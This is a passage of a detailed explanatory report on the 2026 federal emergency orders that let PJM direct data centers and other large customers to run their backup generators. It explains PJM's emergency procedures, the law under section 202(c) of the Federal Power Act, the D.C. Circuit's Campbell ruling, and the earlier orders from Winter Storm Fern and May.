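# The July 2026 heat-wave order on data centers' backup generators in the PJM grid

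## How the PJM grid balances supply and demand in a heat wave

On June 30, 2026, as a heat wave built over the eastern United States, the Department of Energy authorized PJM Interconnection, the country's largest grid operator, to make data centers and other very large electricity customers run on their own backup generators. PJM could use this authority only as a last resort, around the point when it would have to cut off customers. It warned utilities on July 2 and July 3 that it might do so, but it never ordered the switch during the early-July heat wave, according to *July 2026 heat dome events highlight environmental, situational awareness risk factors* (Hanson, 2026), an account for ReliabilityFirst, which oversees grid reliability in much of the region.

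### What PJM runs and what it owns

PJM directs the flow of power across all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C., an area with 67 million people. The initials stand for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Maryland, the three states at its original core. According to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) page *What is PJM and what does it do?*, PJM was for decades a pool through which utilities shared power, and in 2002 it became the country's first fully functioning regional transmission organization.

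PJM runs the wholesale markets in which power companies buy and sell electricity, decides from minute to minute how much each plant should produce, and plans new lines, but it owns no plants or lines itself. PJM (2024) has compared its staff to air traffic controllers, who direct equipment that belongs to other people. PJM's staff direct more than 1,400 generating sources and about 88,000 miles of high-voltage line. The utilities that build, own and operate those lines are called transmission owners. A household in Baltimore or Richmond doesn't deal with PJM but gets its power through a local utility, which maintains the wires on the street and sends the bill.

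This division of labor also applies in emergencies. PJM's dispatchers cannot directly control the power supply to a neighborhood or the generators behind a data center. They instruct a transmission owner, which passes the instruction to the local distribution utility, which reaches the customer. In *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026), the July 3 extension of the backup order, the Department of Energy notes that PJM is both the balancing authority and the reliability coordinator for its area. As balancing authority, it keeps supply and demand matched. As reliability coordinator, it has the final say on safe operation and can declare an energy emergency, which no other type of entity may do.

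### Megawatts, reserves and the hardest hour

Grids can store only a little electricity, so, according to PJM's *Power in Balance*, operators must respond instantaneously when demand changes. Large conventional generators across the eastern half of the continent turn in step, at a speed that produces 60 cycles of alternating current per second. When customers draw more power than the plants put in, the difference comes from the energy of the generators' rotation, so they slow down and the frequency drops. If it drops far enough, relays automatically disconnect blocks of customers. At 57.5 cycles per second, power stations also begin to disconnect, which worsens the shortfall.

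Engineers measure power in megawatts (MW). Averaged over a year, one megawatt supplies roughly 800 American homes, but it supplies considerably fewer on a hot afternoon when air conditioners are running. A gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts. Peak demand is the highest demand in a day or season. On July 2, demand from PJM's customers peaked at 162,713 MW at 5:55 p.m., according to a preliminary count in *June Hot Weather Operations* by Dajewski (2026), who manages PJM's dispatch.

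Heat works on both sides of the balance. Air conditioners raise demand while machinery fails and hot air saps the output of gas turbines. At the July 2 peak, Dajewski reported, 18,363 MW of generation was out of service; Hanson gives 12,800 MW as the seasonal norm. Against such losses PJM keeps reserves, meaning capacity that is not needed at the moment but can deliver at short notice. PJM (2026), in Manual 13, its manual for emergency operations, sorts them by speed:

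- Synchronized reserve must be available within ten minutes, from generators already turning in step with the grid or from customers who can cut their use that fast.
- Primary reserve, also called contingency reserve, has the same ten-minute limit but can include plants that start from a standstill. It must at least cover the largest single loss that PJM could suffer, such as the failure of its biggest generating unit.
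- Operating reserve takes in everything available within 30 minutes.

For the 30-minute reserve that it schedules a day ahead, PJM uses a simple formula:

*reserve = forecast peak × (forecast error rate + forced outage rate)*

Both rates are based on the previous three years. The first reflects how far PJM's 6 p.m. forecast fell below the next day's peak, excluding days when the forecast was too high, since those did no harm. The second reflects breakdowns that plant owners reported after 6 p.m., too late for the next day's plan.

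A grid can be harder to balance after demand peaks than at the peak. Wind and solar output depends on the weather, so other sources have to supply the net load, which is demand minus wind and solar output. On a summer evening, solar output falls faster than air conditioning use, so net load can peak later than demand. Dajewski put PJM's net load on July 2 at 148,990 MW when demand peaked and 153,498 MW when net load peaked. Gas, coal, nuclear and other plants, together with imports, therefore had to cover about 4,500 MW more even though customers were using less.

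Three days earlier, on June 29, this effect left PJM short of reserves even though demand was unremarkable, peaking at about 144,000 MW. PJM's *System Operations Report* (2026) lists five pricing intervals between 7:59 and 8:20 that evening in which reserves fell below the requirement. PJM explained that solar output dropped faster than slow-responding steam plants could ramp up, while a transmission limit was also restricting the flow of power.

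### The steps before a blackout

PJM's emergency notices have different levels, which accounts for much of the confusion over what happened in July. PJM issues an advisory or an alert a day or more ahead. It issues a warning in real time to tell companies to get ready. Only an action requires them to do something. On July 2 and July 3, PJM issued backup generator warnings. A backup generator action would have required the switch to backup power.

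Well before any of that, PJM can call plants back from maintenance. Its log of July operations records one such recall on June 25 (PJM, 2026). Owners had until the start of June 29 to finish maintenance, after which PJM would class any plant still out as on a forced outage.

The day before an expected shortage, PJM issues a maximum generation and load management alert. Owners of power plants and power lines then look for testing and repairs they can postpone. With this alert, PJM also declares the first of three levels of Energy Emergency Alert (EEA). The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes binding standards for the grid, sets these levels. The relevant standard, *EOP-011-4* (2026), also requires operators to have plans for such emergencies.

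| Level | Condition |
|---|---|
| EEA 1 | All available resources are committed to meeting demand, firm sales and reserves, and the operator is worried about keeping up its contingency reserve. |
| EEA 2 | The operator can no longer meet expected energy needs in the normal way and is calling on customers to use less, but still holds its minimum contingency reserve. |
| EEA 3 | The operator cannot hold that minimum. Cutting off customers is under way or imminent. |

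An operator may skip alert levels if events move quickly. Before EEA 3, though, it must have every available generator online and must have used its agreements with customers to cut demand.

Those agreements are called demand response. Companies known as curtailment service providers sign up factories, shops, offices and other sites, which are paid in advance for promising to use less grid power when PJM calls. The reductions are then mandatory. PJM used demand response six times in the summer of 2025, and in its May outlook for summer 2026, PJM (2026) expected to use it again in extreme heat.

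PJM divides demand response into two groups based on environmental permits. *Hot Weather Operations and Load Management Events, July 2-3*, by Baker (2026), who manages PJM's demand-side markets, defines emergency demand response as generators on customers' premises whose permits let them run only after an EEA 2. Everything else is pre-emergency demand response, which PJM can call without declaring an EEA 2. PJM calls the pre-emergency group first, then declares an EEA 2 and calls the generators.

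PJM took both steps on July 2 and again on July 3. So it called on some customers' generators on those two days, under contracts that paid for the service and were separate from the backup order.

Demand response sites have 30, 60 or 120 minutes to comply, depending on their registration, so a dispatcher has to decide early, based on a forecast. When PJM called the emergency group at 5:00 p.m. on July 2, the slowest sites had until 7:00 p.m., more than an hour after demand had peaked.

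If the gap remains, PJM orders maximum generation, and plants run above the highest output they offer in normal trading. PJM also buys emergency power from its neighbors and cuts exports as needed, and it can ask the public to conserve. If trouble develops too fast for these steps, PJM can use a "deploy all resources" action, which sends every available generator to full output at once and has demand response sites reduce use as soon as PJM dispatches them. Since June 2026, PJM's plan has also included a backup generator action. According to the American Public Power Association, a trade group of community-owned utilities, this action comes after generation and load management are exhausted and before the two measures that ordinary customers would notice.

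In a voltage reduction, utilities lower the voltage on local lines by 5 percent, and many appliances then draw slightly less power. Recent tests cut demand across PJM by only 0.7 percent, which would be around 1,100 MW on a day like July 2.

PJM can also shed load, which means deliberately cutting off customers so that the whole system does not collapse. PJM calls this a "manual load dump." It declares EEA 3 when it issues the warning for this step, so an EEA 3 can begin while everyone still has power. Once PJM gives the order, transmission owners have five minutes to disconnect the amount of load it specifies. They are supposed to rotate the cuts where feasible, and their plans must give priority to hospitals, police, 911 centers, wastewater plants, and the gas and telephone networks. In a general shortage of generation, only the zones that are themselves short have to shed load.

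Dispatchers can change the order of all these steps or run several together.

### Regional shortages and local bottlenecks

So far the problem has been too little generation for the region as a whole, so a megawatt saved in Chicago helps as much as one saved in Virginia. The problem can also be a transmission limit, which means the power exists but the lines cannot safely carry enough of it to where people want to use it.

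A transmission line overheats if it carries too much current. Heavy flows over long distances also lower the voltage at the receiving end, and the voltage can collapse if the flows grow too large. If a line or plant suddenly fails, the remaining lines have to carry the extra flow, so operators cap flows before any line reaches its rating. Once flows reach that cap, the only remedies are more generation or less demand on the receiving side of the bottleneck.

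In early July the far side was Baltimore, Washington and Virginia, in the Baltimore Gas and Electric, Pepco and Dominion utility zones. Dajewski reported that PJM had to restrict flows into this area on groups of lines whose combined load it caps to protect voltage. Hanson traces the July 2 backup generator warning to the same three zones, where generation outages added to the transmission constraints. PJM logged both of its backup generator warnings under "transmission security", the heading for line problems. The emergency steps under that heading are separate from the regional ones but similar, and they do not trigger an EEA, so in principle PJM could cut off customers in one zone without declaring an energy emergency.

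The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *The Grid Worked, PJM's Excuses Did Not* (2026) calculates that PJM had about 6,500 MW of operating reserves above the requirement in the hottest hours of July 2, and that reserves were always at least 55 percent above it. The association represents companies that buy power, and it objects to the price. Even if its calculation is right, a surplus across the region does little for Washington when the transmission lines into the city are full. Much of the surplus may also have come from customers who had already cut their use, since PJM called on about 6,100 MW of demand response that day.

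An emergency can also be purely local, as one in Baltimore was the previous summer. Before dawn on August 11, 2025, equipment at a critical substation began to fail, which put up to 1,200 MW of demand around the city at risk. PJM (2026) reports that it called pre-emergency demand response in the Baltimore zone at 10 a.m. and emergency demand response at 2:15 p.m., then reduced voltage by 5 percent at 3 p.m. Studies still showed a danger of widespread outages in the city near the afternoon peak, so PJM ordered load shedding, the last resort, at 3:52 p.m., less than six hours after its first call on customers. The cut was about 20 MW and lasted 28 minutes, far smaller than the outage it was meant to prevent.

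### How a data center backs itself up

Computer servers crash if the power fails for even a fraction of a second, so data centers have both batteries and backup generators. The batteries take over immediately and typically last a few minutes, which gives the generators time to start and pick up the load. The generators usually do this in well under a minute. Most burn diesel from tanks that commonly hold enough for a day or two, though some sites use natural gas.

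A single diesel unit at a large data center typically produces 2 to 3 MW, about as much as a freight locomotive. A site that draws 100 MW therefore needs about 40 units of 2.5 MW each, and its owner usually adds spares in case a few fail to start. In its order, the Energy Department referred to "tens of gigawatts" of readily available backup generation but gave no figure for PJM's territory.

Most of these generators power only their own building and send nothing to the grid. When a data center switches to them, demand on the grid falls, which helps as much as an equal increase in supply. If the data center is behind a transmission bottleneck, as those in northern Virginia were in July, demand falls where PJM needs it to.

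Air pollution is the obstacle to using data centers' backup generators to support the grid. Diesel engines emit soot and nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, and many backup units lack the pollution controls that a power plant would need. Regulators allow this because they expect the engines to run rarely. Federal rules set no time limit in an emergency, such as a loss of grid power, but generally limit testing and maintenance to 100 hours a year. State permits often add their own limits. A heat wave that strains the grid without cutting off power does not clearly count as an emergency under these rules, so a data center that ran its generators at PJM's request without a federal order could violate its permit.

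## The emergency power in section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which dates from 1935, lets the Secretary of Energy require the generation or delivery of electricity in an emergency. Since 2015, it has also shielded from liability anyone who breaks an environmental rule to comply with such an order. The Energy Department issued both of its June 30 orders for PJM under this section.

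### The text, clause by clause

The Secretary can use the power during a war or after determining that an emergency exists. Under the U.S. Code, the cause can be a sudden increase in demand for electricity; a shortage of electricity, of facilities to generate or transmit it, or of fuel or water for power plants; or the broad category of "other causes". The Act does not define "emergency".

The Energy Department's own rules define an emergency mainly as an "unexpected inadequate supply of electric energy", as quoted in the Natural Resources Defense Council's *Motion to Intervene and Request for Rehearing*, an environmental group's challenge to one of the plant orders described below. The cause may be breakdowns, weather, a jump in demand or a lack of fuel. When the Department adopted these rules in 1981, it explained that a utility could rely on them in an unexpected shortage but had to solve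 long-term problems itself, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026), a background report for Congress.

In an emergency the Secretary may require temporary connections between facilities, and the generation, delivery, interchange or transmission of electricity. The Secretary chooses whichever of these, in the Secretary's judgment, "will best meet the emergency and serve the public interest". The Congressional Research Service reads this as discretion to require almost any temporary change in how the power system runs. The neighboring section 202(b) is much narrower, with exceptions that section 202(c) lacks. It lets FERC order utilities to connect and exchange power, but FERC can't make them enlarge their plants for the purpose or sell power when that would leave their own customers short.

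The Secretary can act on request or unprompted, and the statute, as quoted in PJM's *FPA 202(c) Temporary Connection and Exchange of Facilities during Emergency* (2024), allows this "with or without notice, hearing, or report". PJM requested the backup order. Nobody else had a right to object before it was issued, but an aggrieved party can ask the Department for a rehearing afterwards and then petition a federal appeals court.

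The 1935 text sets no fixed limit on how long an order can last. Congress added a 90-day limit in 2015, but only for orders that may conflict with a federal, state or local environmental law. The Secretary can renew such an order any number of times, for up to 90 days each, if the Secretary finds each renewal necessary to meet the emergency. Before renewing, the Secretary must consult the federal agency with the relevant environmental expertise and adopt the conditions that agency considers necessary, or explain publicly why any omitted condition would defeat the purpose of the order.

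The same amendments limit how much the plants may run. Under the U.S. Code, an order that may conflict with environmental law can require generation "only during hours necessary to meet the emergency and serve the public interest". As far as practicable, it must also be consistent with environmental law and minimize environmental damage. The backup order does this mainly by letting the generators run only when PJM calls for them.

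If obeying an order causes a company to break an environmental rule, the law does not treat that as a violation, and neither regulators nor private citizens can sue over it under environmental law. This protection holds even if a court later sets the order aside. It covers only what is "necessary to comply", so a data center that started its diesel generators on a hot afternoon because the grid looked strained, without an instruction from PJM, would have no obvious claim to it.

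So it matters whether an order requires generators to run or only permits them to. The backup order says PJM is "authorized" to direct the generators, but they must run once PJM does so. The Department of Energy (2026) had already addressed the wording in February, when it granted the power company NRG's request for rehearing on the January orders. The department quoted the Environmental Protection Agency's description of orders that "would require" data centers and other owners to operate their backup generators.

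The statute covers costs in one sentence. If the parties to an order can't agree on terms, the government can hold a hearing, before or after the order takes effect, and set just and reasonable terms, including the "compensation or reimbursement" due to any party. Who ultimately pays is a separate dispute. For the July backup order, the Department of Energy told affected parties to file any necessary changes to their rates with FERC, but it did not set a price for data centers' diesel.

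### From wartime shortages to storms and heat waves

Congress wrote section 202(c) with the power shortages of the First World War in mind. Factories filling war orders had used up the power supply around Niagara Falls, Buffalo and Pittsburgh, while generating capacity sat idle in places that had no lines to share it. Klass and Owen (2026), in *The President and the Power Grid*, trace the section to an official inquiry into those shortages. A Senate committee called the section "a temporary power designed to avoid a repetition" of the shortages and noted that droughts could cause similar trouble.

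The Federal Power Commission, which regulated interstate electricity at the time, used the power 22 times during the Second World War. In June 1941 it issued ten orders in one day for the Southeast, where defense production had increased demand. One of them required a 110,000-volt circuit between utilities in New Orleans and Mississippi. After the war, the power was rarely used. The Congressional Research Service cites a compilation of 29 uses before 2000, only seven of them outside the war.

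In 1977 Congress split up the Federal Power Commission and gave most of its work on electricity to the new FERC, which has five members with staggered terms, no more than three of them from one party. Congress gave the emergency power to the Secretary of Energy, a single cabinet officer who answers to the president. Section 202(c) still gives the power to "the Commission", so Energy Department orders cite section 301(b) of the 1977 law, which transferred the power to the Secretary.

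The Congressional Research Service counts 39 events from 2000 through October 1, 2026, in which the Department used the power, 23 of them related to weather. One event can involve many orders. The Department issued 20 for Winter Storm Fern in January 2026, for example. Of the 39 events, 16 occurred in the 25 years from 2000 through 2024 and 23 in the 21 months that followed.

Orders before 2025 either required particular generators to run as needed or temporarily connected the main Texas grid to its neighbors. The shortest came in September 2023, when a heat wave strained the Texas grid. It allowed one coal unit and 16 gas units to exceed their pollution limits for four hours on each of two days if the grid needed them. A similar order for the Carolinas in June 2025 lasted less than two days.

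A few orders lasted much longer. Between June 2017 and March 2019, the Department repeatedly renewed permission for two coal units in Virginia to exceed mercury limits while a transmission project was under construction. But the permission would no longer be needed once the new line was working.

### Orders to keep old plants open

On May 23, 2025, the Department used section 202(c) for a different purpose, to keep a retiring power plant available. Secretary Chris Wright issued the order for J.H. Campbell, a coal-fired plant of about 1,500 MW in Michigan that was due to close in about a week. Its owner, Consumers Energy, had spent years arranging replacements, and both state regulators and the Midwest's grid operator had approved the closure. A week later, Wright did the same for two oil- and gas-burning units at Eddystone, Pennsylvania, in PJM's territory, one day before they were to close.

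Klass and Owen found that the Campbell order was the first the Department had issued without a formal request from a utility, a state or a grid operator. PJM had not asked for the Eddystone order either, though it issued a statement supporting it. In December 2025 the Department issued orders for four more coal plants, two in Indiana and one each in Washington and Colorado, and in June 2026 for a coal plant in Florida. It keeps renewing the first orders as they expire.

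The Department's justification was a shortage several years away. In a July 2025 report on the grid, the Department projected that demand would grow by 101 gigawatts by 2030, with data centers accounting for about half the growth. It estimated that if plants retired as announced, the expected time without enough power would rise from 8.1 to 817 hours a year. It also cautioned that grid operators would not let this happen, and that the figure represented growth in AI and data centers that the grid could not accommodate.

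By May 2026, the net cost of the orders keeping the Campbell plant open had reached $43 million, according to the company's lawyer, though opponents put it much higher, Inside Climate News reported. In November, *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant* (Walton, 2026) reported that the company said it had spent more than $300 million. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the net cost subtracts what the plant earned by selling power. FERC proceedings will decide how much of the cost customers across the Midwest must pay.

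### The Campbell ruling

Michigan, Illinois, Minnesota and a group of environmental organizations challenged the first Campbell order in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Challenges to other orders followed. In Colorado, the challengers to the order for the Craig coal plant included two power suppliers, Tri-State and Platte River (2026). The court put other petitions on hold until it had decided the Campbell case, according to a summary by the law firm Jones Day, *DOE Orders on Availability of Coal-Fired Power Plants Challenged in Court* (2026).

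At the hearing on May 15, 2026, the judges pressed both sides to define an energy emergency. The government's lawyer argued that the Department need not wait for a blackout, as Rives (2026) reported for S&P Global. That is a fair point, because an order issued after a blackout begins does little good. The challengers replied that the authority was for imminent emergencies and that the Department had not shown one.

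In *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026), decided on September 11, the D.C. Circuit ruled 3–0 against the Department of Energy (DOE) and vacated the order. The court limited section 202(c) to a risk of substantial harm from inadequate supply "that calls for immediate action by DOE in particular", rather than by the states.

Judge Pillard, who wrote the opinion, based this limit on the Act's structure. Section 202(a) encourages utilities to coordinate voluntarily. Section 202(b) allows compulsion, but only when a state or utility asks for it. Section 202(c) comes last, which suggested to the court that Congress meant it as a last resort. States have also decided which power plants to build and close for almost a century, and the Department's reading would have let it override those decisions wherever it preferred a different plant.

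The court also found the Department's evidence insufficient. According to the Climate Litigation Database's summary in *People of the State of Michigan v. U.S. Department of Energy*, the Department had pointed to "the mere possibility of an electricity supply shortfall" without specifying how severe it would be, where or when it might occur, or how likely it was. Howland (2026), in *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*, quotes the court's further objection that the Department's reading "invites frequent federal interventions" and threatens the stability of the energy market.

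In *Richmond Power & Light*, a 1978 case that the Natural Resources Defense Council cites, the same court had already described section 202(c) as a provision for temporary emergencies in which demand exceeds supply.

The Department asked for a rehearing on October 26, arguing that the judges had wrongly required it to defer to the states. West Virginia and 12 other states supported the request. Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling* quotes them as complaining that the ruling limited the Department's powers "at a hard moment for the grid". The states are therefore divided over a ruling that rests on state authority. Because the court had struck down only the first order for Campbell, the Department issued a seventh in November. Howland (2026), in *DC Circuit rejects DOE bid to overturn Campbell coal plant decision*, reported on December 8 that the court had denied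 the rehearing request.

### What the ruling means for a heat-wave order

An order that lasts a few days in a heat wave has a much stronger legal basis. The D.C. Circuit gave extreme weather as an example of the short crises for which the government had traditionally used the power. In its June request, PJM named the days it was worried about and the demand it expected, including about 162,860 MW on July 2. The Campbell order lacked such specifics about timing and severity.

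The requirement that the emergency call for action by the Department "in particular" is also easier to meet. The court had in mind cases in which states, utilities and regional grid operators are unable or unwilling to respond. PJM was the regional operator, and it asked for help with a shortage that could cross state lines within minutes. States issue many of the generators' air permits, so a challenger could still argue that they could have relaxed the permits themselves, but a dozen separate waivers would not have given PJM authority to order any generator to run.

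The order's reasoning is more open to legal challenge than its purpose. In the July 3 extension, the Department of Energy cited the hot weather, but it also relied on five-year forecasts, two executive orders and the administration's plan for winning the AI race. After the Campbell ruling, that material adds little legal support. The extension also ran through July 7, although PJM expected peaks of only about 140,000 MW on July 4 and 5, more than 20,000 MW below the July 2 level. PJM justified the extension by citing the strain that prolonged heat puts on equipment. That is plausible because PJM had run short of reserves on June 29, when demand was not much higher than the peaks expected on July 4 and 5, but a court would probably want more detail than the order gives.

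The Congressional Research Service describes two pending bills that would limit the emergency power. S. 4337 would let the Department delay a plant's retirement only if the grid operator asked and nothing else could meet the emergency. H.R. 7977 would restrict the power to emergencies that already exist or will occur within six months, and would end every order after 90 days. Neither bill's limits would have prevented the July backup order.

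### Can the Secretary command a customer's own generator?

The Campbell ruling leaves open whether the emergency power covers data centers' backup generators, which, unlike Campbell, usually sell no electricity to the grid. The Congressional Research Service calls the backup orders a "seemingly novel use" of the power.

The difficulty begins with section 201(b) of the Act, which divides authority between the federal government and the states. Federal jurisdiction covers interstate transmission and wholesale sales. It does not extend, "except as specifically provided", to facilities that generate power or distribute it locally, or to lines carrying power that their owner alone consumes. A data center's backup system closely resembles these excluded facilities. Data centers are also end customers, which come under state jurisdiction, as Bloomberg Law's *Energy Regulator Staves Off Critique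 in New Data Center Orders* notes in connection with a separate FERC matter.

The Department answers that section 202(c) is one of the exceptions. In the backup order, it calls the section "a specific grant of authority" over generation, delivery and transmission, language that closely tracks the exception in section 201(b). The text supports this argument. Section 202(c) refers to "generation" without specifying whose, whereas section 202(b) is about what a "public utility" must do. If "generation" covers a coal plant that Michigan would otherwise regulate, it is hard to see why it would not cover a smaller generator with a different owner. In May, PJM openly requested authority over "customer-owned backup generation facilities", and the Department of Energy (2026) quoted that request when granting it.

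No one appears to have made the opposing case against the backup orders themselves, but a data center's lawyer could adapt an argument from the Eddystone dispute. The Natural Resources Defense Council argues there that the Department can order only what section 202(c) lists, and that a duty to stay "available" isn't on the list. Cutting consumption isn't on the list either, and that is all the grid would get from a data center's switch to its own diesels. The Department would reply that the diesels are generating, which is on the list, and that the statute doesn't require the power to go anywhere in particular.

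Some history favors the challenger. In June 1941, the Federal Power Commission ordered utilities in the Southeast to connect their systems. The same day, it addressed customers' use of electricity in a document, cited by Klass and Owen, whose title begins "Recommendation for Curtailment". The choice to recommend rather than order is suggestive at most, because the Commission may have had practical reasons for it.

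The Department's 1981 rules are a bigger problem for it. As published in the eCFR, the official online edition of federal regulations, they apply section 202(c) to any "entity" that owns or operates facilities for generating, transmitting or distributing power. They define an entity as a "private or public corporation (utility)", a government agency, a municipality, a cooperative or an association of these. A company with forty diesel generators is clearly a corporation that owns generation. Whether it is an entity depends on the word "utility" in parentheses, and few people would call a data center a utility. The Department seems to have the better argument on the wording of the Act, but its case is weaker under its own rules, which it could amend.

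No court has ruled on any of this, and a test case would be hard to bring. The orders expire within days, before the Department would normally decide even a request for rehearing. In July PJM never told anyone to switch to backup power, so no data center could claim that the order had forced it to run its generators. Data center owners may not want to sue anyway, because a ruling that the Secretary lacked this power would also cast doubt on their protection from pollution claims in future emergencies. Some of their advisers already assume that the Secretary has the power. In a May note to clients, *DOE’s Emergency Order Signals New Role for Data Centers’ Backup Power* (2026), the law firm Gibson Dunn described private backup power as something that grid operators can, with the Department's approval, "compel into service", and expected the industry to pay more attention to that risk when negotiating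 contracts.

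## January to June 2026: backup generators become part of PJM's emergency plan

PJM first received authority over customers' backup generators in January 2026, during Winter Storm Fern, and again during a hot spell in May. It did not use the authority either time. Over the same months, PJM turned a procedure it had drafted during the storm into a standing part of its emergency manual. Its members endorsed the change on June 24, six days before the backup order.

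### The January letter and the 35-gigawatt estimate

Energy Secretary Chris Wright announced the policy on January 22, as Fern approached. He told the country's grid operators in a letter, *Leveraging Backup Generation Facilities During Energy Emergencies* (Department of Energy, 2026), that his staff were preparing section 202(c) orders for backup generation. An operator that expected an emergency only had to notify the department, "even merely by phone call". Wright would then review the facts and could let the operator use the generators as a last resort before EEA 3, the highest level of energy emergency. He thought it would be wrong to call on hospitals and military bases early, and he left operators to decide whose generators to use first.

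Wright wrote, without citing a source, that "tens of gigawatts" of backup generation were available. The department's press release that day, *Energy Secretary Prepares to Unleash Backup Generation Ahead of Winter Storm Fern* (2026), put the figure at more than 35 gigawatts nationwide. Wright had already used that number in December 2025, when he told a gas industry conference that emissions rules were keeping the generators idle. E&E News' *Wright floats backup generators as grid fix* reported that the department did not respond to a request for the data behind the figure.

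35 gigawatts is probably too low an estimate of installed backup capacity. Peter Adams, an environmental engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in an article carried by The Laconia Daily Sun that he had found documentation of at least that much diesel capacity at data centers alone, though comprehensive data is hard to find. *Diesel Generators at Data Centers*, a report by the Better Data Center Project, which works to limit the industry's environmental harm, estimates that U.S. data centers had 55 gigawatts in 2024. It also counts 27 gigawatts of generators with permits at Virginia data centers by the end of 2025.

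These generators could relieve the grid by less than their combined capacity, because a data center that switches to diesel takes off the grid only what it was drawing, however many spare generators it owns. The Better Data Center Project puts U.S. data centers' consumption in 2024 at about 200 terawatt-hours, an average of about 23 gigawatts. If every data center had switched at once that year, the grid would have gained roughly that much, less than half of the generators' rated capacity. Data centers have grown since then, and factories and stores have generators too, so the national figure could well be 35 gigawatts or more. But a generator in Oregon can't help Baltimore, and the department gave no regional breakdown.

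### The orders for Winter Storm Fern

The Department of Energy issued the first backup-generator order on January 24, for Texas, according to its *Energy Secretary Issues Emergency Order to Secure Texas Grid* (2026). PJM applied for one on January 26, and Wright signed it at 6:58 that evening. He issued a similar order for Duke Energy in the Carolinas the same day. The department later extended PJM's order through February 2 and Duke's until noon on February 3.

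The Department of Energy's order for PJM, *Order No. 202-26-06*, covered backup generation, including batteries, at data centers and other large industrial and commercial sites, whether or not it could feed the grid. PJM could direct these sites to run their backup power just before or during an EEA 3. Wright exempted generators that served a "critical reliability or backup need", such as those at hospitals, 911 centers, airport traffic control, water plants and gas pipelines. Owners still had to pay any emission fees and buy any allowances they owed. If PJM used the authority, it had to send the department a list of the generators within a day.

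Another clause kept the generators from counting as capacity resources, the plants and other suppliers that PJM pays in advance to be available. Owners therefore couldn't use the order to claim those payments, and PJM couldn't count the generators toward the capacity it needs for future years.

PJM did not need to use the order during the storm, according to *Manual 13, Emergency Operations*, a presentation to PJM's members (Dajewski, 2026). Some data centers in its territory ran their generators that weekend, but under demand response contracts. In *Data centers support grid resilience during extreme weather*, Adam Scarsella of Voltus, which arranges such contracts, reports that NTT's data centers in Virginia switched to backup generation at peak hours from January 24 to 26. Voltus has an interest in the story, but the backup order was not the main reason they ran, since Wright signed it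 on the evening of January 26.

Nobody seems to know how many generators ran in Virginia during the storm. A spokeswoman for the state's environmental regulator said data centers don't have to report when they run their generators, according to *Data Centers in PJM Grid Can Rely Solely on Generators*, e-mc2.gr's repost of an Inside Climate News article.

### The generators that ran in Florida

Backup generators did run under federal orders in Florida, where the cold arrived a week later. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Prevented Blackouts & Saved American Lives During Winter Storms* (2026) reports that more than 100 local entities used about 300 MW of backup generation on February 2, including at hundreds of Publix supermarkets.

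A review of the event by the Florida Municipal Power Agency, which supplies city-owned utilities, supports part of that figure (*GM Comments Super Bowl Fern Event, Outcome and Lessons*, 2026). The agency credits 39.3 MW of generators owned by cities and utilities and 35 MW at Publix with lowering demand in its power pool. These are rated capacities, so the actual reduction may have been smaller.

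The agency had feared it would have to cut off customers on the morning of February 2, but demand peaked at about 3,720 MW, 480 MW below the forecast. Even at full output, the generators would explain only about 15 percent of that gap. FMPA also credits households and businesses that shifted their use away from 6 to 9 a.m. The forecast may also have been too high, since the previous evening's peak was more than 300 MW below forecast.

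These arrangements had little in common with PJM's. In FMPA's order, the Department of Energy let listed backup units run at full output regardless of their permits (*Federal Power Act Section 202(c): FMPA Order No. 202-26-13*, 2026). FMPA (2026) listed an estimated 54 MW of units at water and sewage plants, city halls, police buildings and Publix stores. Orlando's utility sent the department a similar list, which included diesel generators at water plants, Publix sites and the airport (Woody and Gillingham, *DOE 202 Request*, 2026). Neither list names a data center, and both rely heavily on water plants, which PJM's order exempted.

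The Florida utilities also had days to prepare, and they made requests rather than issuing orders. *Winter Park Officials Report No Major Power Disruptions During Prolonged Cold Snap* (Kassab, 2026) says that officials in Winter Park, near Orlando, called large customers, including Publix and a hospital company, and asked them to run their generators at peak hours. This is good evidence that city utilities can enlist willing customers they already know, but much weaker evidence that a regional operator could switch hundreds of megawatts of data centers to backup generators at short notice.

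The Department of Energy called its five winter backup orders "the largest demand response program in American history". That can be true only of the capacity the orders made available, not the amount used. The only use the department reported was the 300 MW in Florida, and PJM called on about 20 times as much ordinary demand response on July 2.

### May: a shortage in maintenance season

PJM made its next request on Sunday, May 17, more because of spring maintenance than record demand. Power plants do much of their maintenance before the summer peak, and many were shut when temperatures rose into the nineties. In PJM's letter to Wright, *Request for Emergency Order Under Federal Power Act, Section 202(c)* (Bryson, 2026), head of operations Michael Bryson forecast demand of about 135,000 MW on Monday and Tuesday evenings, with 40,400 MW of generation out of service. He expected less than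 5,800 MW of reserves at Monday's peak, too little to meet PJM's day-ahead requirement. PJM had already recalled what plants and lines it could and declared an EEA 1.

PJM could run short in May even though its demand forecast was almost 28,000 MW below the July 2 peak, because about 22,000 MW more generation was out of service.

Wright granted the request on Monday, May 18, in the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-23* (2026), which ran through Wednesday. Most of the terms repeated January's, including the reference to tens of gigawatts, but the order dropped the sentence about paying emission fees and buying allowances. Wright also defined the emergency more narrowly, limiting it to PJM's region for three days, whereas January's had been "across the continental United States" for the winter. The narrower finding fits better with the limits that the D.C. Circuit set in September. But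 his reference to an "unexpected increase in demand" was incomplete, because planned maintenance accounted for a large part of the shortage.

*DOE allows PJM to curtail data center power to prevent blackouts* (Zhang, 2026) described the order as permission to curtail data centers, which is how it would look to a grid operator. PJM did not use the order. Demand peaked at 136,222 MW at 5 p.m. on May 19, and PJM managed with about 710 MW of pre-emergency demand response in the Baltimore, Washington and Virginia zones and 110 MW around Columbus, Ohio.

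The margin was thin in the eastern zones. According to *Hot Weather Operations*, PJM's review of the three days (Dajewski, 2026), PJM would have had to use the backup order if it had lost a large generator or a critical transmission facility there. This was an ordinary contingency, since operators always plan for the loss of their largest unit or line.

### From a storm-week draft to Attachment O

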